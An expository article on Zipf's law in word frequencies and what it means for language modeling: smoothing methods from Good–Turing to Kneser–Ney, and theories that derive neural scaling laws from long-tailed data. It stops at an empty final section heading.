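# Zipf's law in language data and its consequences for language modeling

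## What Zipf's law says about word frequencies

Zipf's law is the empirical observation that a word's frequency in a long text is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, where the most frequent word has rank 1. The second most frequent word occurs about half as often as the first, and the tenth about a tenth as often. The law is named after George Kingsley Zipf (1902–1950), a Harvard philologist who studied it for twenty years, though others had noticed it before him. It holds approximately in nearly every language in which researchers have counted words, and similar patterns appear in city populations, incomes and visits to websites.

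For language modeling, the rare words at the bottom of the frequency list matter most. A few words make up most of any text, and most words are rare, so anyone who estimates word probabilities by counting has plenty of data on *the* and almost none on *parentheses*. *Distributions in text* (Baroni, 2006) reports that *parentheses* occurs exactly once in the Brown corpus, a million words of American English from around 1960.

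A corpus is any collection of text gathered for study or for training a model. A token is one occurrence of a word in the corpus, and a type is a distinct word, however often it occurs. For example, *to be or not to be* has six tokens and four types. Choices such as whether to count *didn't* as one word or two, or *The* and *the* as the same type, change the numbers but not the overall shape of the frequency distribution. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens before it. Its loss is the average, over some test text, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that came next. The loss is infinite if the model gives probability zero to even one token that then occurs. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 words has a perplexity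 of 1,000.

### The formula and Mandelbrot's correction

Write f(r) for the frequency of the word at rank r. Then

f(r) = K / r^s

where K is a constant for the text and s, the Zipf exponent, is close to 1. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log f(r) = log K − s log r, the equation of a straight line with slope −s. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, the ranked words therefore fall along a descending line. With s = 1, every tenfold step in rank cuts the frequency tenfold.

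Measured exponents vary around 1. In *Empirical and Theoretical Bases of Zipf's Law*, Wyllys (1981) fitted regression lines to eight corpora and got slopes from −0.89 to −1.04. Baroni's exponents range from 1.04, for 325 million tokens of the Italian newspaper *la Repubblica*, to 1.09, for the written part of the British National Corpus (BNC). Baroni fitted only the first 10,000 ranks. This choice affects the exponent because the slope differs between parts of the ranking.

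The misfit is easy to see among the top few words, which occur less often than a line through the rest would have them. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot proposed a repair in 1953:

f(r) = K / (r + b)^s

The shift b matters only when r is small. In Baroni's example, with K = 60,000, s = 1 and b = 1, the predicted count of the top word drops from 60,000 to 30,000, while the count of the word at rank 1,000 drops from 60 to 59.94. Setting b to 0 gives the original law. With a nonzero b, the curve is no longer straight on log-log axes, so simple regression can't fit it directly.

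### Zipf and the people before him

In *The Repetition of Words, Time-Perspective, and Semantic Balance*, Zipf (1945) credited the law's graph and formula (rank times frequency equals a constant) to Edward Condon's work in 1928. Many writers now trace the law to the French stenographer Jean-Baptiste Estoup's work in 1916. Zipf credited Estoup with a different finding, that the number of new words in each successive sample of 1,000 words is roughly inversely related to the size of the vocabulary already met.

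Zipf's own first book on the subject, in 1932, approached the matter from the other end. It consists mostly of diagrams and word lists. For the Latin of Plautus, the Chinese of Beijing and a set of American newspapers, Zipf counted how many types share the same frequency, and found that this number falls off roughly with the square of the frequency. In the form Zipf gave it in 1945, with n_c for the number of types that occur c times, the relation is

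n_c × (c² − 1/4) = constant.

The 1/4 in the 1932 relation comes from rounding. If the word at rank r has an ideal frequency of K/r, and its actual count is the nearest whole number, then the types with count c are those for which K/r lies between c − 1/2 and c + 1/2. There are K/(c − 1/2) − K/(c + 1/2) of them, which simplifies to K/(c² − 1/4). The 1932 relation and the rank law therefore describe the same distribution. The relation fits James Joyce's *Ulysses* (260,430 tokens, 29,899 types) well. Zipf reports 906 types that occur five times, 637 that occur six times and 222 that occur ten times. Multiplying these numbers by c² − 1/4 gives about 22,400, 22,800 and 22,100.

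Zipf first charted log frequency against log rank in his 1935 book, *The Psycho-Biology of Language*. The book also included an anonymous suggestion, which Zipf later attributed to J. C. Whitehorn, that the newspaper counts follow the harmonic series 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. In 1949, *Human Behavior and the Principle of Least Effort* extended the curve to a wide range of human activity and proposed a cause for it. Wyllys admires Zipf's industry but harshly criticizes his mathematics, saying that Zipf apparently drew the lines by eye, saw slopes near −1, and took −1 to be the true value.

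### A worked example: *Tom Sawyer*

Mark Twain's novel is a common classroom example, and it is small enough to check by hand. Lecture slides from Stanford University list its word counts. At rank 10, *he* occurs 877 times, so rank times frequency is 8,770. At rank 20, *but* occurs 410 times, giving 8,200 (the slides print 8,400, so either the count or the product is a misprint). At rank 30, *be* occurs 294 times, giving 8,820. The product rises to 10,440 at rank 90 and falls back to about 8,000 by rank 500. Between rank 10 and rank 8,000, the count falls from 877 to 1, while the listed products all stay between 6,000 and 10,440. The products for the top three words are much lower, at 3,332, 5,944 and 5,325 (the slides misprint the last as 5,235), and Mandelbrot's b corrects for this shortfall.

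The slides give the book's length as 71,370 tokens in one place and 71,730 in another. The larger figure probably has two digits swapped, since course slides from Pomona College (2024) give 71,370 for the same counts. The difference is half a percent and doesn't affect anything here.

The frequency spectrum gives a stricter test. It is the number of types n_c that occur exactly c times, for c = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If s = 1 and the word of rank r occurs K/r times, rounded down, then a word occurs at least c times when r is at most K/c, so K/c types occur at least c times. Of these, K/(c + 1) occur at least c + 1 times, which leaves K/c − K/(c + 1) = K/(c(c + 1)) types that occur exactly c times. Every type on the list occurs at least once, so there are K types in all, and the share that occur exactly c times is 1/(c(c + 1)).

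| Occurrences | Types in *Tom Sawyer* | Share of 8,018 types | Share under the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,993 | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 1,292 | 16.1% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 664 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 410 | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 to 10 | 918 | 11.4% | 10.9% |
| more than 10 | 741 | 9.2% | 9.1% |

The last column has no adjustable parameter, which makes the match rather surprising, but the match depends on the rounding rule. Zipf's rounding to the nearest whole number would put 67% of types at one occurrence and 13% at two, which is far off for this book.

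A singleton is a word that occurs exactly once, and singletons remain common in larger collections. They make up 46% of the types in the Brown corpus by Baroni's count, and also 46% in the written BNC, which is 87 times as long. The share is lower in speech, at 35%. As a collection grows, some singletons occur again, but new ones appear.

### How much of the text sits in the tail

Suppose a language has 100,000 words and follows Zipf's law with s = 1. The probability of the word at rank r is 1/(r × H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100,000, or about 12.09. The most frequent word makes up 8.3% of all text. The running sum reaches half of H near rank 240, so about 240 words make up half of the text. The sum up to rank 10,000 is 9.79, so the remaining 90,000 words make up about 19% of the text, although none of them has a probability above 1 in 120,000.

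This is the long tail, and it matters in practice because rare words are common as a group. Baroni reports an observation by the speech researcher Bernd Möbius that engineers often tolerated poor modeling of rare units because each one was rare, even though a given sentence is almost certain to contain at least one. In the ideal language above, a sentence of 20 independently drawn words would have only about a 1.5% chance of containing no words beyond rank 10,000.

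### The missing mass and Heaps' law

The missing mass is the total probability of all words that have not yet appeared in the training text. Counting gives no information about these words, so a model builder can use the rate at which the missing mass declines to judge how much more text will help.

Let the word at rank r have probability K/r^s, with s above 1 and no limit on the vocabulary. After N tokens, the expected count of that word is NK/r^s. Words with an expected count well above 1 have almost certainly turned up, and words with an expected count well below 1 mostly have not. The frontier lies near the rank R where the expected count equals 1, which gives R = (KN)^(1/s). The missing mass is roughly the sum of K/r^s over all ranks beyond R, and that sum is close to K × R^(1−s)/(s − 1). Putting in the value of R, the missing mass falls in proportion to

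N^-(1−1/s).

For s = 1.1 the power is 1/11, so halving the missing mass takes 2^11, or about 2,000, times as much text. This multiple depends heavily on s, falling to 8 at s = 1.5 and rising to about 67 million at s = 1.04, Baroni's figure for *la Repubblica*.

The derivation fails when s is 1 or less. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so no constant K can make the probabilities of infinitely many words add up to 1. Such an exponent can only describe a finite vocabulary. In the 100,000-word language, the missing mass drops by about 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in text over the middle of its range, and after a few million tokens almost no words remain unseen. In real corpora, new words keep appearing at that size and far beyond it, which suggests that the exponent in the tail is above 1.

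The frontier R is also roughly the number of types seen so far, so the vocabulary of a text grows as N^(1/s). This relation is called Heaps' law, after Harold Stanley Heaps, although Gustav Herdan had described it earlier. The missing mass is the chance that the next token is a new word, so it equals the slope of this growth curve. In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, Dębowski (2025) proves that Zipf's law leads to Heaps' law under broad conditions, as a step toward deriving the laws for how neural models improve with scale.

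Measured exponents do not closely fit the formula 1/s for the growth exponent. Dębowski notes that naive estimates on million-token corpora give s near 1 and a growth exponent near 0.8, whereas the formula gives about 1. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (De Giuli, 2026) takes 0.5 as the typical growth exponent, which would imply s = 2.

The slope itself is easier to estimate, by dividing the number of singletons by N (this is the Good–Turing estimate, which underlies much of smoothing). For *Tom Sawyer* it is 5.6%. Baroni gives 2.4% for the Brown corpus and 0.3% for the written BNC, which is 87 times as large. With s = 1.1, the slope should have fallen by only about a third between the two, but it fell roughly eightfold, which corresponds to s of about 1.9. That value is imprecise because the figures come from different corpora and the BNC figure is rounded, but the 2,000-fold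 rule clearly does not describe English over this range.

### Where the law fails

The reason is that the line bends in large corpora. No bend is visible in a short text such as H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*, at 60,160 tokens, but in the BNC and *la Repubblica*, frequencies beyond the first several thousand ranks drop faster than a single power law allows. Baroni cites Le Quan Ha and colleagues, who fitted a large English corpus with two lines, one for the top 5,000 ranks and one twice as steep for the rest. The fall in missing mass from Brown to the BNC requires a tail slope of roughly 2. Zipf had no corpora large enough to show this steeper slope. The familiar "s is about 1" therefore describes the common words, and anyone asking about unseen words needs the exponent of the tail.

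The law also leaves out word order, as Zipf pointed out in 1945. In *Ulysses* the word *say* has rank 100 and 265 occurrences, and it would have the same rank if Joyce had written it 265 times in a row. Zipf's student Alexander Murray Fowler took the 906 words that occur exactly five times in the novel and measured, in pages, the 3,624 gaps between their successive occurrences. Random scattering would make gaps of one page and of twenty pages about equally common. Fowler found instead that the number of gaps falls roughly in inverse proportion to their length, so a word tends to recur soon after it is used.

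This clustering weakens the derivation of the missing mass, which treats every token as an independent draw, but it is unclear by how much. Dębowski considers independent draws a good model of overall word counts. But Baroni reports experiments with Stefan Evert in which statistical models of word frequency extrapolated rather poorly to larger samples, probably because real corpora are so far from random.

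A modern language model's tokens are usually pieces of words produced by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. Berman and Stapleton (2026), in *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers*, applied this to a corpus of film reviews one merge at a time. The frequencies of single characters are far from Zipf's law. As the merges accumulate, the fitted exponent approaches 1, though the fit is worst for the most and least frequent tokens. A byte-pair vocabulary is finite, but a model can spell out a new word from smaller pieces, so an unseen word appears as familiar tokens in an unfamiliar order.

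### Rival explanations

Researchers do not agree on why word frequencies follow Zipf's law. Zipf attributed the pattern to least effort, a compromise between speakers who would rather reuse a few words and listeners who want many distinct ones, but Wyllys points out that he never derived the formula from this idea. Mandelbrot did derive it, by assuming that words with more letters take more effort and minimising the average effort per unit of information. In 1957 the psychologist George Miller showed that random typing gives a similar curve, because any given short string is more likely than a long one and there are far fewer short strings. With 26 letters and a space bar, all equally probable, the exponent is ln 27/ln 26, or about 1.01. Baroni fairly objects that people do not choose words by length, but random typing still shows that the curve alone is not evidence of optimisation. In Herbert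 Simon's rich-get-richer process of 1955, which does not involve letters, each next word is either new, with a small fixed probability, or a repeat drawn in proportion to past use. More recent explanations include a class of near-optimal codes in Ferrer-i-Cancho's *On the class of coding optimality of human languages* (2025) and De Giuli's derivation from randomly generated grammars. All of these yield roughly the same line, so a good fit does not show which is right, and Wyllys lists other distributions, including the lognormal, that also fit word counts well. A better test is to check each process's other predictions against real text. Simon's simplest version, for instance, adds new words at a constant rate, whereas in real text the rate falls.

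## How rare word sequences defeated counting, and how smoothing repaired it

Counts give poor estimates for rare single words, and a language model also has to use context, which makes the shortage of data much worse. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens, so a bigram has two and a trigram has three. An n-gram model predicts each token from the n − 1 tokens before it and ignores everything earlier. Write u for this context, c(u) for the number of times it occurs in the training text, and c(u, w) for the number of times the word w follows it. The simplest estimate is the ratio

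P(w | u) = c(u, w) / c(u)

*Language Models*, a section of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, applies this to H. G. Wells's novella *The Time Machine*. The first 90% of the book (29,402 words) is the training text and the rest is for testing. The pair *the time* occurs 87 times in the training text, 47 of them before *traveller*, so the trigram model gives *traveller* a probability of 47/87, or 0.54, after that pair.

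### One zero ruins a whole text

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a single zero makes the whole product zero. *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling* (Chen and Goodman, 1998) gives an example with three training sentences: *John read Moby Dick*, *Mary read a different book* and *She read a book by Cher*. A bigram model trained on these sentences gives *John read a book* a probability of about 0.06, but it gives *Cher read a book* a probability of zero because *Cher read* never occurs in the training text. A speech recogniser that relied on this model could never transcribe *Cher read a book*, however clear the recording.

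Such zeros are normal in real text. These are the figures for *The Time Machine*:

| | Words | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zipf exponent, fitted to ranks 10 to 1,000 | 1.04 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Types in the training text | 4,315 | 18,535 | 26,982 |
| Singletons, as a share of types in the whole novel | 52% | 82% | 95% |
| Held-out items absent from the training text | 8.4% | 51.5% | 87.0% |

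Collections much larger than a novella have the same problem. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, count 884,647 tokens and 29,066 types in Shakespeare's works. That vocabulary allows about 844 million different pairs, so the works could contain only about 0.1% of them even if no pair occurred twice.

A model trained on so little text mostly memorises it. In the training text from *The Time Machine*, 84% of the word pairs have only one continuation, so a trigram model can often produce only one next word. Its output sounds like Wells, but the samples in *Dive into Deep Learning* contain runs of 7 to 13 words copied from the novel.

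### Good–Turing: estimating the unseen from the rare

Smoothing takes some probability from the n-grams that occurred and gives it to those that didn't. A smoothing method has to specify how much to take and how to share it out. I. J. Good published an answer to the question of how much to take in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

Imagine removing one token from the training text and asking whether its type still occurs in what is left. It is missing only if the type was a singleton. With n_1 singletons among N tokens, this happens for n_1 of the N possible removals, which gives the estimate of the missing mass used earlier:

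n_1 / N.

The same trick works for higher counts. A removed token leaves its type with count c if the type had count c + 1 before. There are (c + 1) × n_(c+1) tokens like this, and sharing them among the n_c types that have count c gives each type an adjusted count of

c* = (c + 1) × n_(c+1) / n_c.

Multiplying each singleton share in the table by the number of types and dividing by the number of tokens gives an estimated missing mass of about 8% for words, 52% for pairs and 87% for triples. The values measured on the held-out text are 8.4%, 51.5% and 87.0%. The check is approximate because the singleton shares come from the whole novel and the type counts from the training part, but the agreement is very good for a formula with no parameters to tune.

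The frequency spectrum of *Tom Sawyer* illustrates the adjusted counts. A count of 1 becomes 2 × 1,292/3,993, or about 0.65, and counts of 2 and 3 become about 1.54 and 2.47. The reductions of 0.35, 0.46 and 0.53 grow much more slowly than the counts, so they look more like a fixed amount than a fixed percentage.

### Why a power-law tail calls for a constant discount

An endless power-law tail makes the reduction exactly constant. Let the item at rank r have probability K/r^s, with s above 1 and no last rank. In N independent draws its expected count is λ = NK/r^s, and the chance that it occurs exactly c times is close to e^(−λ) λ^c / c!, the Poisson formula. Adding this up over all ranks gives the expected value of n_c. The number of ranks with an expected count near λ is proportional to λ^(−1−1/s), so with ranks treated as continuous the sum becomes

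n_c ∝ (1/c!) ∫ e^(−λ) λ^(c−1−1/s) dλ = Γ(c − 1/s) / c!

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions and satisfies Γ(x + 1) = x Γ(x). Dividing n_(c+1) by n_c therefore leaves (c − 1/s)/(c + 1). Putting this into the Good–Turing formula gives

c* = c − 1/s.

Every count loses the same amount, 1/s, whether it is 1 or 1,000, so subtracting a fixed discount suits data with such a tail.

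By the same integral, singletons make up a share 1/s of all observed types, so their share is a rough guide to the right discount. For *The Time Machine*, this gives estimates of about 0.5 for words, 0.8 for pairs and 0.95 for triples. For triples, *Dive into Deep Learning* gets 0.93 from a formula that uses n_1 and n_2. The fitted exponents of 0.69 and 0.47 describe only the upper ranks, and they can't be used as s here because an endless tail needs s above 1.

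The reductions for *Tom Sawyer* are about the right size, but they rise with the count. A ranking that gets steeper toward the rare end would produce this rise, because larger counts come from the flatter upper ranks, where 1/s is larger, while the smallest counts come mostly from the steep tail.

In *Relating Turing's Formula and Zipf's Law* (1996), Samuelsson reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that Turing's formula and Zipf's law differ in the limit. The derivation starts from an "ideal Turing population", in which the adjusted count c* equals the observed count c. Under Turing's formula, c × n_c is then the same for every c, which implies that frequency falls exponentially with rank, much faster than any power law. Samuelsson therefore suggested that Turing's formula pushes estimates toward a geometric distribution, in which each item's probability is a fixed fraction of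 the previous item's.

The assumption c* = c separates the two results. It sets the reduction to zero, whereas a power-law sample has a reduction of 1/s, which reaches zero only as s grows without limit. Samuelsson's own equations for power laws bear this out. Putting them into Turing's formula gives a reduction of (c/s)/(c + 1 + 1/s), which approaches 1/s for large c. With s = 1 the first three values are 0.33, 0.50 and 0.60, fairly close to those for *Tom Sawyer*. (They differ from the constant above because Samuelsson's equations leave out the randomness of sampling.)

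Later work also counts against a special link with geometric distributions. According to *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015), the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass has a small relative error when the tail is roughly a power law, but not for geometric distributions. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) adds that, for power-law tails, the error shrinks roughly as N^(−1/(2s)) in the notation used here, and that hardly any estimator could do better.

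### From add-one to Kneser–Ney

The oldest repair, add-one or Laplace smoothing, ignores all of this. It adds 1 to every count, including the zeros, so that

P(w | u) = (c(u, w) + 1) / (c(u) + V).

Add-one smoothing works poorly when V is large compared with c(u), as it usually is. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from transcripts of questions to a restaurant guide, with a vocabulary of 1,446 words. The word *want* occurs 927 times, 608 of them before *to*. After smoothing, the probability of *to* after *want* drops from 0.66 to 0.26, as if *want to* had occurred only 238 times. The effective count of *Chinese food* falls by nine-tenths. Adding a smaller constant distorts the estimates less, but it still gives every unseen continuation of a context the same probability.

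Chen and Goodman illustrate this second fault with the verb *burnish*. If neither *burnish the* nor *burnish thou* occurs in the training text, a model should still prefer *the*, because it is far more common. Good–Turing has the same fault when used alone, since it gives all unseen pairs the same adjusted count. Consulting a shorter context corrects this.

Katz back-off (1987) combines the two ideas. It treats counts above about 5 as reliable and leaves them unchanged. It reduces smaller counts in line with Good–Turing and distributes the freed probability among the unseen continuations, in proportion to their probability in the next shorter model. A trigram model thus falls back on bigrams, and a bigram model on single words.

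Absolute discounting, which Ney, Essen and Kneser introduced in 1994, replaces the table of Good–Turing reductions with one fixed discount D between 0 and 1. They estimate D as n_1/(n_1 + 2n_2). They could use a single discount because Church and Gale had found in 1991 that the average Good–Turing reduction hardly changes for counts of 3 and up. Absolute discounting also interpolates, meaning it adds the estimate from the shorter context for every word, including words that did follow u.

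Kneser–Ney smoothing (1995) keeps the fixed discount and changes the shorter model. Chen and Goodman's interpolated version is

P(w | u) = max(c(u, w) − D, 0)/c(u) + (D × T(u)/c(u)) × P(w | u′)

where T(u) is the number of different words that follow u, and u′ is u without its oldest word. Each of those T(u) words gives up D, so the second term hands out exactly what the first one saves. A context with many different continuations passes more weight to the shorter model, which makes sense because such a context is likely to have new continuations too.

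The shorter model uses each word's continuation count, which is the number of different words that come directly before it, however often each pair occurs. In the training part of *The Time Machine*, *traveller* occurs 49 times but follows only two different words, *time* and *real*. *Said* occurs 76 times, after 48 different words. Raw counts would make *traveller* a fairly likely guess in an unfamiliar context, whereas continuation counts make it 24 times less likely than *said*.

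This choice also has a mathematical justification. Suppose each word's overall frequency under the smoothed bigram model must match its frequency in the training text. Discounting subtracts D from a word's total count once for every different word that precedes it. To restore the same amount to each word, the shorter model must distribute the subtracted counts in proportion to the word's number of different preceding words, which is its continuation count.

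*Dive into Deep Learning* compares the two approaches on the held-out part of the novella. Its "Laplace" model adds 0.01 to each count, so it smooths less than add-one does.

| n | Perplexity, adding 0.01 | Perplexity, Kneser–Ney |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 841 | 593 |
| 2 | 754 | 312 |
| 3 | 2,481 | 300 |

With the added constant, the trigram model is by far the worst of the three, although its samples read best. Its perplexity stays above 2,400 even with the best constant, because 87% of the held-out triples are new and the model assigns them nearly uniform probabilities. Kneser–Ney smoothing makes the trigram model the best, but only slightly, because it usually falls back on pairs. Longer contexts help more when there is more training text. Jurafsky and Martin report perplexities of 962, 170 and 109 for unigram, bigram and trigram models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*.

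### Chen and Goodman's comparison

Earlier papers had usually compared two smoothing methods on one training set, with differences small enough to be noise. Chen and Goodman implemented all the widely used methods and tuned their parameters on held-out text. They trained bigram and trigram models on four collections: the Brown corpus, business news, telephone conversations and broadcast news. Training sets ranged from about a hundred sentences to about ten million for business news. They compared each method with a simple interpolated model that had one mixing weight for each context length.

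Kneser–Ney and its variants performed best at every training set size on every collection. The best trigram version had a loss up to about 0.25 bits per word lower than the baseline (bits are the units of loss with base-2 logarithms), equivalent to a perplexity about 16% lower. The ranking of the other methods depended on the amount of data. On the two news collections, for instance, Katz back-off outperformed a more finely tuned interpolated model only beyond 50,000 to 100,000 training sentences. Additive smoothing did much worse than the baseline unless data was plentiful.

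In a speech recogniser, each one-bit improvement cut the share of wrong words by about 5.4 percentage points. The best method's error rate was therefore about one point lower than a mediocre method's, a modest gain that required almost no extra resources.

Chen and Goodman also grouped the test n-grams by training count to find where the gains came from. Katz back-off assigned about the right total probability to the n-grams with each count but divided it poorly among them. Kneser–Ney did best on low counts, especially zero, because of its continuation counts. Even with ten million training sentences, trigrams that never occurred in training produced about 40% of the baseline model's loss.

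The ideal discount turned out to be not quite constant. It rises quickly over the first few counts and then levels off. Chen and Goodman's own method, modified Kneser–Ney, therefore uses three discounts, for counts of 1, 2, and 3 or more. Each discount can be estimated from the Good–Turing adjusted count c*:

D_c = c − Y × c*

Here c is 1, 2 or 3, and the value for 3 also applies to all higher counts. Y is the single discount that Ney, Essen and Kneser estimated from n_1 and n_2. If Y were 1, the formula would give the plain Good–Turing reductions. The method beat ordinary Kneser–Ney throughout and became the standard baseline for n-gram models.

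For trigrams in a mid-sized set of telephone conversations, the three discounts were typically about 0.9, 1.5 and 2.1. An endless tail with s above 1 can't produce a discount above 1, so the last two probably come from the flat upper ranks of the trigram list. For counts well above 1/s, the derivation of the constant discount also works with s below 1, because the far tail then contributes little. The exponent of 0.47 for triples in *The Time Machine* would give a discount of about 2.1. The match is partly luck, since the two texts are so different, but it suggests that a single power law is too simple for trigrams and that the three discounts reflect the change in slope between the upper ranks and the tail.

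### The power law as a prior

Bayesian methods start from a prior, a probability distribution over possible models before any data comes in. Early attempts gained little. Chen and Goodman cite a 1995 test by MacKay and Peto in which a Dirichlet prior did slightly worse than ordinary interpolation. A Dirichlet prior adds to counts rather than subtracting a fixed discount from them.

The Pitman–Yor process does have one. Suppose a text so far has N tokens and T types. The next token repeats a type that has count c with probability

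(c − D) / (N + a)

and is a new type with probability

(a + D × T) / (N + a)

where D lies between 0 and 1 and a is a second parameter that matters mainly early on. The number of types then grows as N^D, and the frequencies follow a power law with s = 1/D. The discount is again 1/s, but here it is part of the assumed process, so nobody has to add it as a correction. The rate of new words also falls as the text grows, unlike in Simon's simplest model.

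A language model can give each context its own Pitman–Yor process, which draws its "new" words from the process for the next shorter context. Such a draw may repeat a word that the longer context already has, so an exact calculation must consider how many times each word was drawn from the shorter context. If we assume that each different word in each context was drawn this way exactly once, and set a to zero, the prediction formula becomes interpolated Kneser–Ney, including its continuation counts. Yee Whye Teh published this correspondence in 2006. Kneser–Ney began as a practical fix, but it works so well on language because it approximates Bayesian inference under a power-law prior.

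### What smoothing cannot do

All these methods treat words as unrelated symbols. If *the cat slept* is common in the training text and *the feline slept* never occurs, an n-gram model cannot infer from the first that the second is likely. Smoothing can only estimate the second from how common *feline* and *slept* are in shorter contexts. Class-based models try to fix this by pooling the counts of similar words, but Jurafsky and Martin report that they added little to a well-smoothed model. Neural language models instead represent each word as a list of numbers, learned so that words with similar contexts have similar lists. Evidence about one word then changes the predictions for similar words. Neural models replaced n-gram models largely for this reason. They also avoid a table of counts that grows exponentially with the length of the context.

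Similarity does not help with arbitrary facts such as birthdays, and for these researchers have returned to the singleton count. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that after initial training, a model with well-calibrated probabilities must get such facts wrong at roughly the singleton rate or higher. The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose fact occurs exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts occur once, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong, although later training can teach it to answer "I don't know" instead.

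## Theories that derive neural scaling laws from long-tailed data

Neural models share evidence between similar words, so the arithmetic of unseen n-grams doesn't apply to them directly. Yet their loss also falls slowly and regularly as they get more text, and several theories trace this to a long tail of things to learn. The regularity they try to explain is the neural scaling law. In the form that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave it, a model with M parameters and N training tokens has a loss of

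L(M, N) = E + A/M^α + B/N^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A and B are constants, α is the parameter exponent, and β is the data exponent.

Published estimates of the exponents differ. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and fitted a separate power law to each quantity, with no floor on the loss. Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and included the floor. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of those results from the colours of a published chart, fitted the same formula and got different estimates. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the estimates differed because their own fitting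 program had stopped too early.

| Fit | Floor | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | none | 0.076 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Leaving out the floor explains part of the gap between the first row and the others. Suppose the floor is 1.8 and the loss is 2.4. Halving the part above the floor brings the loss to 2.1, a drop of only an eighth, so a fit to the total loss gives a much smaller exponent.

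### A learner that only memorises

For a model with a fixed, finite number of parameters, textbook theory usually predicts that error falls as N^(−1/2) or N^(−1), where N is the number of training examples. The data-scaling exponents known by 2021 were all below 1/2. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) conjectured that the data must contain an unlimited number of things to learn, and looked for the simplest model with that property.

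In Hutter's model, each training example is a feature with a label, and a given feature always has the same label. The learner memorises the pairs. Someone who picks up the genders of French nouns one by one, without noticing any rules, learns in this way. The learner fails only on a new feature, so the expected error after N examples is the sum over all features of

p_r × (1 − p_r)^N

where p_r is the probability of the feature at rank r. The second factor is the chance that the feature has not appeared yet, and the first is the chance that it comes next. The sum is the missing mass. If the features follow a power law with s above 1, the error therefore falls as N^−(1−1/s), by the derivation given earlier for words.

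If the data instead have m equally common features, the error falls exponentially, roughly as e^(−N/m). If feature frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/N, which is also a power law. A power-law learning curve is therefore not enough to show that the data have a Zipfian tail, although in this model an exponent below 1 is better evidence of one.

In *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Novikov (2026) derives the same exponent from a model of how people and organisations gain experience, with situations in place of features. Novikov argues that a learning curve's shape mostly reflects how often each situation occurs, but warns that three distinct mechanisms produce curves of indistinguishable shape, so nobody can infer a learner's internal structure from its curve.

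Unlike a neural network, Hutter's learner can't generalise. Seeing one noun a thousand times doesn't improve its predictions for a noun it hasn't seen. For the theory to apply to language models, its features must be broader than individual inputs.

### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose such units and call them quanta. A quantum is an indivisible piece of knowledge or skill, such as a fact or the ability to continue a sequence of numbers. The theory has three premises:

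1. Prediction depends on a list of discrete quanta. A model has either learned a given quantum or not, and its loss depends only on which ones it has learned.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and models learn the most useful ones first. A bigger model or a bigger dataset just gets further down the list.
3. The frequencies with which text calls on the quanta follow a power law, so that the quantum at rank r has frequency p_r proportional to 1/r^s, with s above 1.

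A scaling law follows from this if each token depends on only one quantum and learning a quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on every token that depends on it. After a model has learned the first n quanta, its loss above the floor is proportional to the total frequency of the remaining quanta. Both fall as n^−(s−1), as the missing mass does.

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to M, and the parameter exponent is

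α = s − 1.

For data, suppose a model needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it. The last quantum it learns is the one with N × p_n = τ, which makes n proportional to (N/τ)^(1/s). Putting this into n^−(s−1) gives a data exponent of

β = (s − 1)/s.

This is the same exponent as Hutter's. Needing many examples instead of one changes the constant but not the exponent, and it makes individual learning curves less noisy.

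If s = 1.5, the parameter exponent is 1/2 and the data exponent is 1/3. Halving the excess loss then requires four times as many quanta, and so four times as many parameters. It also requires 4^1.5 = 8 times as much data, because the additional quanta are rarer and it takes more text to provide enough examples of each.

The theory therefore predicts that the data exponent β is smaller than the parameter exponent α, with β = α/(1 + α). In Kaplan's results, the data exponent is the larger of the two. From Hoffmann's parameter exponent of 0.34, the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.25. Michaud and colleagues considered the reported 0.28 close enough to slightly favour the theory, though they called the evidence across studies too messy to be decisive. The corrected fit no longer supports the theory. Its parameter exponent implies a data exponent of 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.37, with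 a standard error of 0.02.

*Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) makes essentially the same argument but lets n grow as M^γ, where γ is at most 1 and measures how efficiently an architecture uses its parameters. The parameter exponent becomes γ(s − 1), while the data exponent stays at (s − 1)/s. This removes the discrepancy, because the corrected exponents fit with s at about 1.58 and γ at about 0.60. But a match was likely with two free numbers to fit two exponents, so testing the theory would require an independent measurement of γ.

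### How well the quanta stand up to testing

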